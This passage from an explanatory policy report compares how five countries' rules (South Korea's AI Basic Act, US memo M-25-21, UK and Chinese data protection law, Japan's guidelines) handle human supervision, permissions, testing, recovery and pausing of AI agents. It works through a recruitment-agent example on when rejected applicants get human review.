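Under Article 34, these businesses must manage risks, protect users, keep documents and provide for human management and supervision. They must also be ready to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. The article does not specify whether a supervisor must approve each action or can simply monitor the system, so an agent's checkpoints depend on the business and on more detailed official guidance. The implementing decree reportedly requires the business to publish the name and contact details of the system's supervisor. A rejected applicant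 would then know whom to contact, but that person might work for the vendor and have no power over the employer's decision.

The duties apply to businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services to others. An organisation that only uses a product it has bought is generally a "user" under the Act. A company that sells an AI recruitment agent must therefore provide for human supervision, but an employer that ignores the supervision features may not break the Act. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require the employer to assign competent overseers.

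The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised at least a year without fines. A company that fails to supervise its system would first receive an order to correct the problem and could be fined for ignoring the order. The Act does not specify a stop control, limits on an agent's permissions or a way to undo its actions.

### What the five approaches rely on

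The countries differ partly because they rely on different institutions. OMB can direct federal agencies but not private companies, though standards and contracts may reach those companies. The UK and China can apply their data protection laws to almost any organisation, but only when personal data is involved. South Korea's statute covers particular uses of AI, while Japan's guidelines cover every business use but are voluntary.

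The table compares the main binding text in each country except Japan, which has only guidelines on these points. China's policy on agents is not included because it is not binding.

| | US: M-25-21 | UK: data protection law | China: Personal Information Protection Law | Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision limits** | None specified | Only necessary personal data | Permissions for handling personal data | Least privilege | None specified |
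| **Named person** | Official who accepts the risk | No owner for each agent | No owner for each agent | Person responsible for the worksheet | Supervisor, reportedly named in public |
| **Human checkpoints** | "Suitable" oversight | Intervention on request | Right to refuse a fully automated decision | Mechanisms for human judgment | Human supervision |
| **Testing** | Before release and in use | Impact assessment for risky uses | Impact assessment | Checks by developers and providers | Risk management plan |
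| **Recovery** | Human review and appeals | Restoring personal data | Plans for security incidents | Prompt action on incidents | User protection plan |
| **Pause** | Fail-safe when practicable | None specified | None specified | None in the official outlines | None specified |

All five texts give people some role in important decisions about individuals, but at different times. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants a month. In Japan, the employer would follow the guidelines by having someone judge each applicant. In the UK or China, it could send the rejections automatically and involve a person when an applicant objects. In the US, M-25-21 would apply only if the employer were a federal agency, which would have to offer human review and an appeal where appropriate. In South Korea, the vendor would have to provide for human supervision, which might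 not cover individual cases.

The timing of the review greatly affects how many hours the employer spends on it. At ten minutes per review, checking all 1,000 applicants takes about 167 hours. If only 30 of the rejected applicants object, reviewing their cases takes five hours. But most rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected, and those the agent misjudged may be no more likely to object than the others. An employer that reviews only on request should therefore also check a random sample of the unchallenged rejections.
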